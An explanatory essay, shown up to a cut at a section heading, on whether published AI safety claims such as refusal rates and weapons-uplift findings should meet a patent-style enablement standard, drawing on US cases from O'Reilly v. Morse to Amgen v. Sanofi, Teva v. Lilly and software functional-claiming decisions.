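# Should AI safety claims face an enablement requirement, as patents do?

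## What would it mean to hold an AI safety claim to a patent's disclosure standard?

Enablement is the rule in patent law that an inventor who wants a patent must describe the invention well enough for others in the field to make and use it. AI developers publish claims that a new model refuses dangerous requests, gives no serious help to someone building a weapon, or is safe enough to release. Under a similar requirement for AI safety, a developer making such a claim would have to publish enough information for a competent outsider to do something with it. It is not obvious what the outsider should be able to do, because a safety claim is something people believe or doubt rather than make and use.

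### The patent bargain

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In the United States, the right expires 20 years after the inventor files the application. Examination usually takes a little over two years, so the owner gets about 17 or 18 years of protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Patent Law* (2024), a guide for members of Congress.

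Every patent application contains a specification, which describes the invention in words and drawings, and one or more patent claims, which are numbered sentences that define what the owner may forbid. Suppose a chemist invents a glue that holds at high temperatures. Her patent claim might cover "an adhesive comprising resin A and 5 to 10% of hardener B". A competitor can learn from that sentence what to avoid, but has to read the specification to learn how to cook the resin, including the temperatures, the times and the order of mixing. The USPTO's *Training Materials for Examining Patent Applications* makes the same point.

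That training text calls the inventor's disclosure part of a "quid pro quo" in which the government lets the inventor exclude everyone else for some years, and the public gets the knowledge in return. The text adds that, beyond bare disclosure, Congress required the inventor to teach the public how to make and use the invention, so that it really is available to everybody once the patent runs out. If the chemist could keep her cooking temperatures secret, the public would still not know how to make her resin when the patent ran out after 20 years.

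The enablement requirement comes from paragraph (a) of *§ 112. Specification*, in Title 35 of the U.S. Code. An inventor must describe the invention and explain how to make and use it "in such full, clear, concise, and exact terms as to enable" a skilled person in the field to make and use it. The World Intellectual Property Organization, which runs the system for international patent applications, defines this reader in its *PCT International Search and Preliminary Examination Guidelines* as a hypothetical person with ordinary skill and the common knowledge of the field at the time. So a chemist need not explain how to weigh a powder, but she cannot rely on her readers being geniuses. She can leave them some trial and error, but not what lawyers call undue experimentation, which US courts judge by eight considerations known as the Wands factors.

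A patent's disclosure has to match the full breadth of its claim, which matters for any comparison with AI. If a chemist claims every glue with 5 to 50% hardener, she has to enable that whole range, and a good recipe at 7% may not be enough. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down patents on a large class of antibodies because they didn't enable everything they claimed.

Enablement concerns whether a patent teaches others to make and use the invention, not how good the invention is. The USPTO's *The Enablement Requirement*, a chapter of the examiners' manual, explains that an inventor does not ordinarily have to enable a perfected or commercially viable version, or show that the invention is completely safe. A patent on a mediocre glue can satisfy the rule. It would therefore be odd to apply the standard to AI safety claims in the belief that it certifies quality.

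### What counts as a safety claim

A safety claim is a published statement that an AI model is safe enough, adequately safeguarded or below a danger threshold. This definition closely follows one by four Oxford computer scientists, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a proposal to a leading machine learning conference. They separate descriptive statements from normative ones. "The model scored 94% on this test" is descriptive, but it becomes a safety claim when someone uses the score to argue, for example, that the model is fit for release.

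Developers make these claims in system cards, the reports they publish with a new model, and in safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they will test for and how they will respond. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that twelve leading companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. Safety claims also appear in risk reports and research papers. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute published its own evaluation.

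Three examples give the flavor. They are adapted from illustrations that Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote, not from any company's system card.

- The model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a standard test of whether models turn down harmful requests.
- An external red team, meaning a group that attacks a model to find out what harm it can be made to do, found no uplift above the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Uplift is the extra help that a malicious user gets from having the model.
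- The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure.

These claims differ greatly in breadth. The refusal rate concerns one model and one list of prompts. The infrastructure claim, read naturally, covers every user and every method of attack, including methods nobody has thought of yet. If a company published its infrastructure tests in full and an outsider repeated them perfectly, the outsider would have confirmed the tests but only a small part of the claim. A patent examiner has to compare what the inventor disclosed with everything the inventor claims, and a general call for openness includes no such comparison.

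Developers can also write the limits into the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers safety cases, which are organized arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. One of its example claims is that a system is acceptably safe for summarizing documents within approved business environments. Another is that a system is at least as safe as the previous version on relevant misuse tests. The paper treats even the claim about summarizing documents as a placeholder that more specific claims have to support.

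Developers cite safety claims when they decide to release a model. Lawmakers have started to build on the documents that contain these claims. Hattingh (2025), writing in *Lawfare*, described legislation introduced in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois that would make the voluntary practice of publishing safety protocols a legal duty. Buyers depend on the claims too, because a hospital choosing an AI model, for example, is unlikely to have the staff to test it for dangerous behavior. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need a reliable way to check that the promised safeguards exist, and they want governments to include audit requirements in public purchasing.

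The patent bargain does not carry over neatly to AI safety claims. A developer that publishes a system card may gain customers or face less criticism of its new model, but it gets no monopoly that an official could refuse if the disclosure were inadequate. Holding AI developers to an inventor's duty of disclosure would therefore require a different reward or penalty.

### Re-running and rebuilding

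Under a patent-style disclosure standard, an AI safety claim would have to include enough detail for a competent outsider to do something with it. That could mean enough to re-run the developer's test on the same model and see whether the reported result recurs, or enough to rebuild the safeguard on another model from the published description.

Different safety claims call for different materials. To check a refusal rate, Vishwarupe and colleagues ask for the prompts, the procedure for judging answers, the scoring rules and an identifier for the exact model version. For a claim that a training method cut toxic outputs by 80%, they ask for the training configuration, the model before that training, the reward model (which scored answers during training) and the testing procedure. The refusal materials let an outsider repeat a test, while much of the training list is closer to instructions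 for repeating the training.

A developer can satisfy either demand without satisfying the other. Suppose the developer that reported the 94% refusal rate publishes the prompts, the judging procedure and the scoring rules, and keeps the tested version of the model available. Any competent group can then run the test and see whether it gets a result near 94%. But the published material doesn't explain how the developer got the model to refuse, so a rival whose model refuses less often wouldn't learn how to improve it.

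Suppose instead that the developer publishes its entire method for teaching refusal, including the training examples and settings, but keeps the test prompts private and takes the tested version offline. The rival can build the safeguard into its own model and might find that this model refuses 90% of some other list of prompts. But the rival still cannot tell whether the original model ever refused 94% of the original list.

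Taken literally, the patent rule corresponds to rebuilding, since the statute speaks of making and using. But a regulator or a hospital wants to know whether a safety claim is true of the model in front of it, and re-running the tests bears on that far more directly. Rebuilding serves the patent bargain's purpose of spreading useful knowledge. If one company has found a good way to stop a model from helping with bioweapons, the public benefits if other companies can copy it. However, a patent gives the inventor a monopoly while competitors learn from her disclosure, and a developer forced to publish its method would have no such protection unless it also held a patent.

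Rebuilding a model from its published recipe is weaker evidence than it might seem. If ten laboratories follow the recipe and all get models that reliably refuse, the original claim becomes easier to believe, but if they fail, the recipe may have been incomplete or their models may have been different.

A standard that requires enough disclosure to rebuild an AI system already exists, but it is for openness rather than safety. The Open Source Initiative, the organization behind the usual definition of open-source software, requires that an AI system labeled open source come with its code, its parameters and a description of its training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". In its answers to common questions, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the organization concedes that even a system's creators have trouble replicating training reliably,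 and explains that the definition makes full reproducibility possible without requiring it. Volunteers who tried out the definition were able to sort real systems with it, passing Pythia and OLMo, two openly documented language models, and failing Meta's Llama 2 and X's Grok. The definition does not cover whether a system is safe, and the organization calls responsible development "a separate conversation".

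In the online discussion *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition*, a participant with the username shujisado pointed out that "skilled person" is a term from patent law and worried that it might mean different things in different countries. Another comment in the thread raised the more awkward question of whether the skilled person's skill includes securing the money for data and computing power. Patent law defines its imaginary reader by knowledge, but a reader could understand all the instructions for building a large AI model and still be unable to afford to follow them.

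### Who has proposed what

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply the enablement rule to AI safety claims, though several similar proposals exist.

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) makes the closest comparison with patents. It presents the patent system as a working balance between openness and commercial protection, and cites the European counterpart of the US rule, Article 83 of the European Patent Convention, which requires that qualified practitioners be able to replicate an invention. But it addresses what AI companies should disclose in general, not what should back a particular safety claim. It also recommends as a model the pharmaceutical industry's practices, which it summarizes as "process disclosure rather than technical specifications". That is close to the opposite of enablement, because an inventor could not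 get a patent by describing only her quality-control process.

City, University of London's *The AI Black Box Issue and Patent Disclosure* (2025) suggests that patent law might borrow from the EU AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to document their design choices and how they collect, label and clean their data. Patent applicants could deposit a cleaned-up outline of their dataset, which would give an examiner more confidence that others can reproduce an AI invention.

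*Building Trust* (2024), which proposes additions to system cards, also uses patent-like wording. It recommends standardized safety evaluations on the ground that they would let "a skilled individual" build a substantially equivalent model. This seems to confuse re-running an evaluation with rebuilding a model. People can use a shared test to compare two models, but not to learn how to train one.

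The most developed proposals are modeled on systems other than patent law. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to require reproducible evidence for safety claims. They build on the conference's checklists and on the badges that computing journals and conferences award to papers after reviewers examine their code and data. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly write that AI "needs a prospectus". They draw on securities law, which requires companies that sell shares to tell investors about material risks.

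Brundage and colleagues make an argument, based on financial auditing and similar fields, that weighs against the patent model. They think publication alone cannot settle whether a frontier developer's claims deserve trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. They would have independent auditors examine the private evidence and publish their conclusions. A patent specification, by contrast, must be public, because disclosure is what the inventor gives in exchange for exclusive rights.

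## How do courts decide whether a patent teaches enough?

Judges compare what a patent claims with what its specification teaches. Disputes usually arise when an inventor has made one thing that works and claims everything else that would do the same job. American courts have been ruling on how much a specification must teach since at least 1846, when the Supreme Court considered a patent on making bricks. The leading modern decision is the Supreme Court's *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023), which concerned cholesterol drugs. In it, Justice Neil Gorsuch discussed older cases about telegraphs, lamps and glue at length because he thought they had already settled the principle.

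### Three claims that went too far

Samuel Morse had the idea for his telegraph in 1832. His great difficulty was that electric current weakens along a wire, and he solved it by combining circuits that each had their own battery. He later sued Henry O'Reilly, who had installed a telegraph between Louisville and Nashville. Morse's patent had eight claims, and the Supreme Court easily upheld the seven that covered the apparatus and systems he had designed. The eighth covered the use of electric current, "however developed", to print characters at any distance. Morse added that he did not mean to limit himself to the machinery he had described.

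The Supreme Court rejected the eighth claim in *O'Reilly v. Morse* (1854) because Morse had claimed every way of telegraphing without describing how to make and use them all. The justices reasoned that if such a claim were valid, Morse could have skipped the rest of his specification and announced only that electromagnetism can print at a distance, though everyone agreed that this announcement alone could not get him a patent.

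In *The Incandescent Lamp Patent* (1895), the court ruled against William Sawyer and Albon Man, who had built an electric lamp with a glowing part made of carbonized paper. Their lamp was defective and soon fell out of use, but they had claimed every carbonized "fibrous or textile material", so they accused Thomas Edison of infringing with his much better lamp, which used bamboo. The evidence showed that most fibrous and textile materials do not work in a lamp, and Sawyer and Man's patent would not have helped Edison find the bamboo he used. He had sent men around the world for samples and, after a great deal of testing, chose a bamboo from Japan whose fibers ran more nearly parallel than those of other woods.

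The Court left inventors a way to claim a whole class. It said Sawyer and Man's broad claim might have been acceptable if they had identified a quality common to fibrous and textile materials that made them especially suitable for lamps. A reader could then have used that quality to pick out good materials without testing one plant after another.

In *Holland Furniture v. Perkins Glue* (1928), Perkins had made a starch glue good enough to replace animal glue in wood veneering, but it claimed any starch glue that had substantially the same properties as animal glue when mixed with about three parts of water or less. The specification told gluemakers to choose a starch that would make the glue as good as animal glue, which amounts to telling them to use a starch that works. The Court objected that anyone trying to use the invention, or to avoid infringing the patent, would first have to experiment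 elaborately with different starches.

The justices did not object to narrower claims covering what these inventors had made. Perkins kept its patent on the particular glue it had invented because it had properly described that glue's starch. Sawyer and Man could have limited their claim to carbonized paper.

Morse's eighth claim and Perkins's broad claim were functional claims, meaning they defined a thing by what it achieves. Functional wording makes it easy to claim too much, but an inventor can also claim too much without it. Sawyer and Man's claim named a kind of material instead, and it also failed.

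### What readers can be left to work out

In *Wood v. Underhill* (1846), the Supreme Court accepted a patent's instructions for making bricks by mixing coal dust into clay. The patent gave a general rule for the proportions and two alternatives for clays with some peculiarity. Brickmakers would still have to adjust the mixture occasionally because clays differ, but the Court did not object to that.

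The Court was similarly relaxed in *Minerals Separation v. Hyde* (1916), which concerned a process for separating metal from ore. Users had to run preliminary tests to adapt the process to each ore. Ores vary infinitely in composition, so no inventor could have written down the best treatment for every one, and the Court said that the law does not demand more certainty than is reasonable.

Gorsuch's footnotes in *Amgen* give some smaller examples. In 1876, an inventor kept his claim to a sawmill with curved guides without specifying the curve, because a good mechanic could make a suitable one. In 1881, another kept his claim to a way of separating fats and oils, though he left readers to find the best temperature for each fat. But in 1928 the Court rejected a claim to treating rubber with any of a family of chemicals called disubstituted guanidines. Between fifty and a hundred substances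 fit the description, and the inventor had not identified a shared trait that made them all effective.

Courts tolerate a good deal of tuning, but they are much less patient with specifications that leave the reader to search for what works. This difference probably explains why the ore patent survived and the rubber patent failed. A mine owner had a process that worked and needed to tune it, whereas a rubber maker had to find out which chemicals worked at all. The size of the class cannot explain the outcomes, since the ore patent involved an endless variety of ores and the rubber patent a hundred chemicals at most.

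### Amgen v. Sanofi

Amgen's patents concerned antibodies, proteins that attach to particular targets in the body. LDL receptors remove LDL cholesterol, the "bad" kind, from the blood. A natural protein called PCSK9 attaches to those receptors and breaks them down. In the mid-2000s, several drug companies began looking for antibodies that would attach to PCSK9 and block it, so that more receptors would survive and LDL cholesterol would fall.

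Amgen and Sanofi each developed a drug that did this. In 2011 each company patented the antibody in its own drug, identifying it by its sequence of amino acids, the units that make up a protein. In 2014 Amgen obtained two more patents, in which it claimed every antibody that both binds to specified amino acids in PCSK9's "sweet spot", a stretch of 15 out of the protein's 692, and blocks PCSK9 from binding to LDL receptors. Amgen then sued Sanofi over the two later patents.

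Amgen disclosed the sequences of 26 antibodies that met both conditions and the three-dimensional structures of two of them. The lower courts found that the claims covered a vast number of other antibodies, with at least millions of candidates. Amgen offered scientists two methods for finding the others.

Amgen called the first method the "roadmap". A scientist generates a range of antibodies in the laboratory, then tests which ones bind to PCSK9, which of those bind to the sweet spot, and which of those stop PCSK9 from binding to LDL receptors. Amgen called the second method "conservative substitution". The scientist starts with an antibody that works, swaps some of its amino acids for others with similar properties, and tests whether the new antibody still works.

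The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough. Sanofi conceded that Amgen had enabled the 26 antibodies, but Amgen had to enable everything it claimed. Gorsuch called the two methods "little more than two research assignments". The roadmap described the trial and error by which Amgen had found its own antibodies, and others would have to repeat that process to find more. Substitution was also uncertain, because scientists could not always predict how changing a single amino acid would affect what an antibody does.

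He borrowed an illustration from a brief by law professors. Suppose a combination lock has 100 tumblers with 20 positions each, which gives 20 to the power of 100 possible settings, or roughly a 1 followed by 130 zeros. An inventor finds and publishes 26 combinations that open the lock. She then claims all the combinations that open it, and tells readers to try settings at random and record the ones that work. Her instructions would produce some working combinations, but readers would have to find them by trial and error.

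Gorsuch admitted that the lock analogy might oversimplify a bit. One simplification is that a nearly correct combination doesn't open a lock, while an antibody that resembles a working one is more likely to work than a random one. Conservative substitution relies on this. A version of that method that reliably predicted which substitutions would succeed might have changed the result. The Court said that such methods might suffice for other claims in other patents.

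The Court also repeated the exception from the lamp case. An inventor does not have to describe every member of a class, and one or a few examples may be enough if she also discloses "some general quality" running through the class that makes it fit for the purpose. Amgen had identified what its antibodies do, but no common feature that would let a scientist predict which antibodies will do it.

Amgen complained that the lower court had asked how long it would take to make every antibody in the class. The justices agreed that this is the wrong test, but they didn't think the lower court had used it. They also agreed that the law has a single enablement standard for all inventions, though a broader claim needs more teaching to meet it. Amgen warned that a ruling against it would destroy incentives for breakthrough inventions. Gorsuch answered that balancing incentives against disclosure is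 Congress's job.

### The Wands factors

Lower courts and patent examiners need something more specific than "reasonable" to work with. To judge whether experimentation is undue, they use the eight factors from *In re Wands* (1988), another antibody case:

- how broad the claims are
- what kind of invention it is
- what the field already knew
- how much skill an ordinary practitioner has
- how predictable results in the field are
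- how much direction the inventor gives
- whether the inventor provides working examples
- how much experimenting the reader would still have to do

The factors have no fixed weights or passing score. In *Amgen*, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases, focused mainly on three problems: Amgen's claims were far broader than its examples, the science was unpredictable, and the specification gave too little guidance. In a predictable field such as mechanics, a single drawing might be enough to support equally broad claims.

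The Supreme Court did not mention the factors when it affirmed that decision, which left some doubt about whether they still applied. The USPTO's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024) told examiners to keep using them in every field of technology. The guidelines do not have the force of law, but they are based on three Federal Circuit decisions issued soon after *Amgen*.

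In the first, *Baxalta v. Genentech* (2023), Baxalta had disclosed 11 antibodies and a way of producing and screening more, but had claimed a class of antibodies defined by their function, with potentially millions of members. The judges saw no material difference from *Amgen* and ruled against Baxalta. They also saw no meaningful difference between the "undue" experimentation of *Wands* and the unreasonable experimentation of *Amgen*.

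The patent in *Medytox v. Galderma* (2023) claimed a way of using a botulinum toxin, made without animal protein, whose effect lasts longer in patients than that of toxins containing such protein. The claim required a responder rate, meaning the share of patients who respond, of "50% or greater", which the court read as extending to 100%. But the specification had at most three examples above 50%, and the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the patent office, found that a skilled practitioner could not get above 62% without undue experimentation. Medytox had therefore enabled only about the bottom quarter of the range it claimed, and the court upheld the board's decision against it. A developer that advertises a refusal rate of "at least 90%" uses the same open-ended wording.

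The third case, *In re Starrett* (2023), was about a computer-readable medium for telepathic communication. The claim contained 47 "or" clauses. The board counted over 140 trillion versions of the claim, seemingly by treating each "or" as a choice between two options, which gives 2 to the power of 47 combinations. The specification did not explain how the elements worked, and the judges concluded that "much is claimed, and little is enabled".

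### Teva v. Eli Lilly

In April 2026, a patent claim built on a functional class of antibodies survived on a single finished example. After *Amgen* and *Baxalta*, one might have expected any such claim to fail unless the inventor disclosed a great many of the antibodies.

Teva and Eli Lilly sell competing migraine drugs, Ajovy and Emgality. Both are antibodies that block CGRP, a signaling molecule involved in migraine. Teva sued Lilly in 2018 over three patents, and a jury found in 2022 that Lilly had willfully infringed them (Big Molecule Watch, *Federal Circuit Reverses JMOL and Reinstates Jury Verdict in Teva v. Lilly*, 2026). A typical claim, which Eli Lilly (2024) reproduced in its appeal brief, covers a method of treating headache, or making it less frequent, by giving a person "an effective amount of an anti-CGRP antagonist antibody" that is humanized. An antagonist antibody blocks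 its target, and a humanized one is an animal antibody altered to more closely resemble a human one.

The claim covers treatment with every humanized antibody that blocks CGRP, whatever its structure. Teva disclosed one such antibody and several from mice. Lilly argued that the claim was invalid for the same reason as those in *Amgen*. The trial judge agreed and overrode the jury in 2023.

The Federal Circuit reversed the trial judge on April 16, 2026, in a precedential opinion, *Teva Pharmaceuticals International GmbH v. Eli Lilly and Company*. According to Akin's *Patentee Secures Reversal of JMOL on Written Description and Enablement*, the judges said that Lilly's comparison would have been more persuasive if Teva had claimed the antibodies themselves. But Teva had claimed only their use, for the "limited purpose of treating headaches". Scientists already knew about antibodies that block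 CGRP, and humanizing them was routine. The judges therefore asked whether a skilled practitioner could determine, without undue experimentation, which of these antibodies treat headaches. They found the answer in the specification, which states that all of them do.

Readers of Amgen's patent had to find the antibodies themselves, while readers of Teva's patent could already make that patent's antibodies and needed to learn what to use them for.

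This looks less generous to Teva given the earlier history of the dispute. Lilly had previously challenged six Teva patents before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board. The board invalidated those that claimed the antibodies and upheld those that claimed their use against headache, as Morgan Lewis' *Federal Circuit Breathes New Life into Methods Claiming Use of an Antibody* (2026) explains. In those proceedings Lilly had said that the antibodies were well known, which weakened its later argument that readers would struggle to make them. Fish & Richardson's *Teva v. Lilly* treats this reversal as the main lesson of the case.

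Other drug companies objected, most fully in the *Brief of Merck Sharp & Dohme LLC and Ipsen Biopharmaceuticals, Inc* (2026), which supported a rehearing. The two companies had an interest in the outcome, since they said they now risked infringing patents on treatments they had developed independently. They read the decision to mean that Amgen would have won its case if it had merely claimed "a method of lowering LDL cholesterol" by giving patients any antibody that binds and blocks PCSK9.

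That isn't quite right, because the judges in *Teva* also relied on the antibodies being well known and easy to humanize. Amgen probably could not have shown the same about antibodies to PCSK9's sweet spot, which companies had only recently started to look for.

The companies' point about breadth is harder to answer. A class of compounds often has only one medical use, and a patent on that use can keep competitors out as thoroughly as a patent on the compounds, even competitors whose drugs are structurally different and work better. Teva's defenders can reply that if its discovery really was that blocking CGRP treats headache, its monopoly is only as wide as that discovery.

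Merck and Ipsen also objected to the precedent behind the ruling, *In re Herschler* (1979). Herschler had found that a solvent, DMSO, helps steroids pass through the skin, and the court allowed him to claim its use with steroids generally without describing them all. But he had named the ingredient that produced the effect. In Teva's patents, the companies argued, the antibodies produce the effect, and Teva had defined them by their function. They suggested that inventors who find a new use for known compounds write means-plus-function claims, which are functional claims limited to what the specification shows and its equivalents.

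Lilly asked the full Federal Circuit to rehear the case, saying the ruling "opens a truck-sized hole" in the law, according to Law360's *Eli Lilly Urges Full Fed. Circ. To Scrap Teva's $177M IP Win*. Amgen and Sanofi, who had opposed each other in 2023, jointly supported a rehearing, as reported in Law360's *Amgen, Sanofi Team Up To Urge En Banc Antibody IP Review*. The court denied Lilly's request in the fall of 2026, which left the $177 million verdict in place. One judge dissented, saying the holding "creates confusion" about enablement for method claims, according to Law360's *Eli Lilly Loses Full Fed. Circ. Bid*. The case is not over, and Law360's *Teva, Eli Lilly Spar Over Possible New Drug Patent Trial* describes a further dispute over whether the Massachusetts court should hold a new trial on the patents' validity.

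### Who has to prove it, and as of when

The burden of proof changes once the patent office grants a patent. Before that, an examiner who thinks an application teaches too little must explain why, and USPTO guidelines ask for reasons and evidence tied to the Wands factors. Afterwards, courts presume the patent is valid, and a challenger must prove otherwise. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Microsoft v. i4i* (2011) that this takes clear and convincing evidence, which is a stricter standard than the "more likely than not" used in most civil cases.

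This affects how much one can read into *Teva*. Fed Circuit Blog's *Opinions & Orders, April 16, 2026* (2026) reprints the opinion's introduction, in which the judges noted the jury's finding that Lilly had "failed to prove" the claims invalid. A trial judge may override a jury only if no reasonable jury could have reached its verdict. The Federal Circuit therefore did not have to find that one example is enough for a class of antibodies, only that a reasonable jury could decide Lilly hadn't proved otherwise.

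Judges assess a disclosure as of the date the inventor filed the application. An inventor cannot make up for an inadequate specification with later experiments or with tools that others invented after filing. Amgen's expert testified that nobody could yet translate an antibody's sequence into a known three-dimensional structure, and predicted that whoever managed it would win a Nobel Prize. In 2024 three scientists won one for computational protein design and for predicting protein structures with AI. But software from the 2020s could not have helped someone at the time of Amgen's original application identify which antibodies would work.

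A later filing date can make enablement easier to show, because the imagined reader knows more by then, but it can also make it harder to show that the invention was new and not obvious compared with what people already knew. Merck and Ipsen accused Teva of relying on a 2005 date before the board, to argue that its invention was not obvious, and on a 2006 date in court, where it benefited from a publication that had appeared in between.

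### Describing an invention, enabling it and proving that it works

The same paragraph of the patent statute also contains a written description requirement, which is easy to confuse with enablement. Helm and Murray (2026) write in *Fed. Circ. In July* that the specification must show that the inventors possessed the idea of the claimed invention. This requirement concerns what the inventor had already conceived when she filed the specification, whereas enablement concerns what readers can do with it.

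An inventor can satisfy one requirement and fail the other. Suppose a chemist's specification gives a general technique that would let any competent reader make a thousand resins. If she later claims one particular resin that she had never thought of, her readers could have made it, but she didn't possess it. If she instead gives the exact formula of a new hardener but doesn't say how to make it, and no skilled reader could work that out, she has described the hardener without enabling it.

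An inventor who claims a class of things must disclose either a representative number of its members or structural features they share. Dinsmore's *Teva v. Lilly* traces this test to a 2010 decision, *Ariad v. Eli Lilly*. The test can be demanding, and Merck and Ipsen pointed to a 2014 case in which 300 antibodies were not enough. But Teva passed with one humanized antibody, for much the same reason that it met the enablement requirement. Cooley's *What Teva v. Eli Lilly Means for Written Description and Enablement* (2026) reports that the Federal Circuit thought the trial judge had been too strict, because she had not allowed for how much was already known in the field or for the fact that Teva claimed a method of treatment.

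An inventor can meet both requirements without proving that the invention works well. In *Wyeth LLC v. AstraZeneca Pharmaceuticals LP* (2026), decided three months after *Teva*, the Federal Circuit considered how close to such proof an inventor must come. Wyeth had claimed a method of treating lung cancers that resist certain drugs by giving patients a daily "unit dosage" of any compound that blocks a growth receptor in a particular way. It disclosed three such compounds and showed that they killed cancer cells in laboratory dishes. A jury awarded Wyeth $107.5 million, but the trial judge held the claims invalid, and the Federal Circuit agreed.

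The judges accepted that Wyeth did not need the kind of clinical evidence that drug regulators demand. But its claims required a daily dose that has a therapeutic effect in a patient, so showing that the compounds killed cells in a dish wasn't enough. Wyeth gave no working example of such a dose. It offered ranges that it called "general" and "projected" without explaining where they came from or how to choose within them, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Circuit Finds Method-of-Treatment Claims Including In Vivo Dosing Limitations* (2026). Wyeth also couldn't rely on doctors to work out the dose, because the court held that readers' own skill cannot be the only thing that enables a limit written into the claim, according to McDermott's *CAFC Affirms Lack of Enablement Ruling Due to Gaps in Specification* (2026).

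The National Law Review article points out that Teva's claim was similar to Wyeth's, since both involved giving people an effective amount of something from a functional class. Their specifications differed more clearly. Teva had said that all the antibodies work, while Wyeth had said that the right dose depends on the patient, the compound, the severity of the disease and several other things. The judges quoted Wyeth's statement against the company as evidence that finding a dose was complex and individual.

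Merck and Ipsen disputed that they all do, calling it "an extraordinary proposition" because many drugs aimed at a proven target still fail to help patients. They also said that the testimony supporting it came from Teva's own experts, and that Lilly had never admitted it.

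## What happened when software patents claimed results instead of methods?

Samuel Morse lost his broadest claim, but later inventors kept writing functional claims, and some of them won. The Wright brothers steered their airplane by twisting its wings with a cable that turned the rudder at the same time. Their patent claimed "means" of moving the wings and rudder, without limiting the claim to that mechanism. Glenn Curtiss built a plane with hinged flaps that the pilot worked separately from the rudder, but the Wrights still successfully enforced their patent against him. Lemley (2013), in *Software Patents and the Return of Functional Claiming*, uses the story to show how broad functional wording can make a patent.

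### Echoes in an oil well

Functional claims were common by the 1940s, when the Supreme Court considered one in *Halliburton Oil Well Cementing Co. v. Walker* (1946). To position a pump correctly, oil companies needed to know how far down the oil was, so they sent a burst of gas down the well and timed the echo. An earlier machine relied on the speed of sound in open air, about 1,100 feet per second, which turned out to be wrong inside a well.

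Cranford Walker found a way to measure the depth of the oil in a well without knowing the speed of sound. The pipe in an oil well comes in sections of equal length, and the collar at each joint returns a faint echo. If an engineer counts 100 collars, 30 feet apart, above an obstruction in the well, the obstruction is 3,000 feet down. If its echo takes 6 seconds and the oil's takes 8, the oil is 4,000 feet down.

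To make the collars easier to count, Walker added a tube to the earlier machine. The tube was a third as long as a section of pipe, and it amplified the collars' echoes while filtering out other echoes. Some of his claims described this tube, but he sued Halliburton under claims that covered any "means" of tuning the machine to the collars' echoes. Halliburton used an electric filter instead of a tube.

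The Court struck down those claims. Justice Hugo Black wrote that nobody knew how many devices could make the echoes clearer, and that Walker's wording would cover all of them, including devices not yet invented. If Walker had described his tube in the claim, a rival could have defended itself by showing that its own device came later. Black thought it absurd for a patentee to get "greater coverage by failing to describe his invention than by describing it".

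Walker's specification explained how to build the tube, but the justices objected to the claim because it was indefinite, meaning that it did not make clear to the public what Walker had invented. Indefiniteness is a separate defect from lack of enablement.

### The 1952 compromise

Patent lawyers complained to Congress, which restored functional wording in the Patent Act of 1952 but attached a condition. Under what is now section 112(f), an inventor may claim a "means" of doing something without describing that means in the claim. The claim then covers only the "corresponding structure, material, or acts described in the specification and equivalents thereof". Structure here means what a thing is, as opposed to what it does.

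Lemley's example is a claim to a "means for processing data", which, read literally, would cover an abacus or a pencil and paper. Under section 112(f), if the specification describes only an iPad, the claim covers the iPad and its equivalents. Walker's claims would probably have survived under this rule, but they would have covered only his tube and its equivalents, so he would have had to argue that an electric filter was equivalent to the tube.

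Lawyers soon saw claims with "means for" wording as narrow and easy for competitors to avoid. The share of claims with this wording fell from 24% in 2001 to 7% by early 2013, according to a count by Dennis Crouch that Lemley cites.

### Appropriate programming

In software, the "structure" behind a function is hard to identify, because the same computer can be programmed to do almost anything. The Federal Circuit's *Aristocrat Technologies Australia PTY Ltd. v. International Game Technology & IGT* (2008) concerned an electronic slot machine that let players choose which positions on the screen could win. The claim included a "control means" that, among other things, paid out when the right symbols appeared in the chosen positions. The specification's only explanation of how this worked was that a skilled worker could set up the game on any standard machine with "appropriate programming".

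The judges held that this disclosed no structure, since every computer needs programming. An inventor who claims a "means" for performing a function and relies on a computer to perform it must disclose an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for doing so. Aristocrat pointed to an equation in its claim, which calculates the number of winning arrangements by multiplying together the number of positions the player has chosen in each column. Two positions in each of five columns, for example, give 2 to the power of 5, or 32. The judges answered that the equation describes an outcome, not a way of achieving it.

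Aristocrat also argued that a skilled programmer could build the game from the patent. That was plausible, but the judges said the argument confused two requirements. A programmer's ability to fill the gaps might satisfy enablement, but the patent itself also had to show which of the many possible programs Aristocrat had invented.

The Federal Circuit had been much more lenient in *Fonar Corporation v. General Electric Company* (1997). Fonar had patented a way of getting MRI images at several angles from a single scan. General Electric objected that Fonar had not properly disclosed its software routines, as Quimbee's *Fonar Corp. v. General Electric Co* explains. It relied on the best-mode rule, which requires inventors to disclose the best way they know of carrying out the invention. The judges held that Fonar only had to describe what the software did, because a skilled programmer can normally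 write the code from that.

Lemley, who quotes the holding, reports that the court took the same view of enablement. In 1990 it had called turning a complete idea into code "a mere clerical function to a skilled programmer". The court had been stricter in 1983, when it invalidated a patent on a machine-tool control system because the owner had named an essential translation program but kept the program itself as a trade secret. Lemley writes that later decisions overwhelmingly go the other way.

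*Fonar* and *Aristocrat* are easier to reconcile than they look. A good programmer needs little help to write a program that does a given job, so a short description in a patent can be enough to enable it. But different programmers might do the job in different ways, and their skill doesn't justify giving the patentee rights to all of them.

### How software patentees came to own goals

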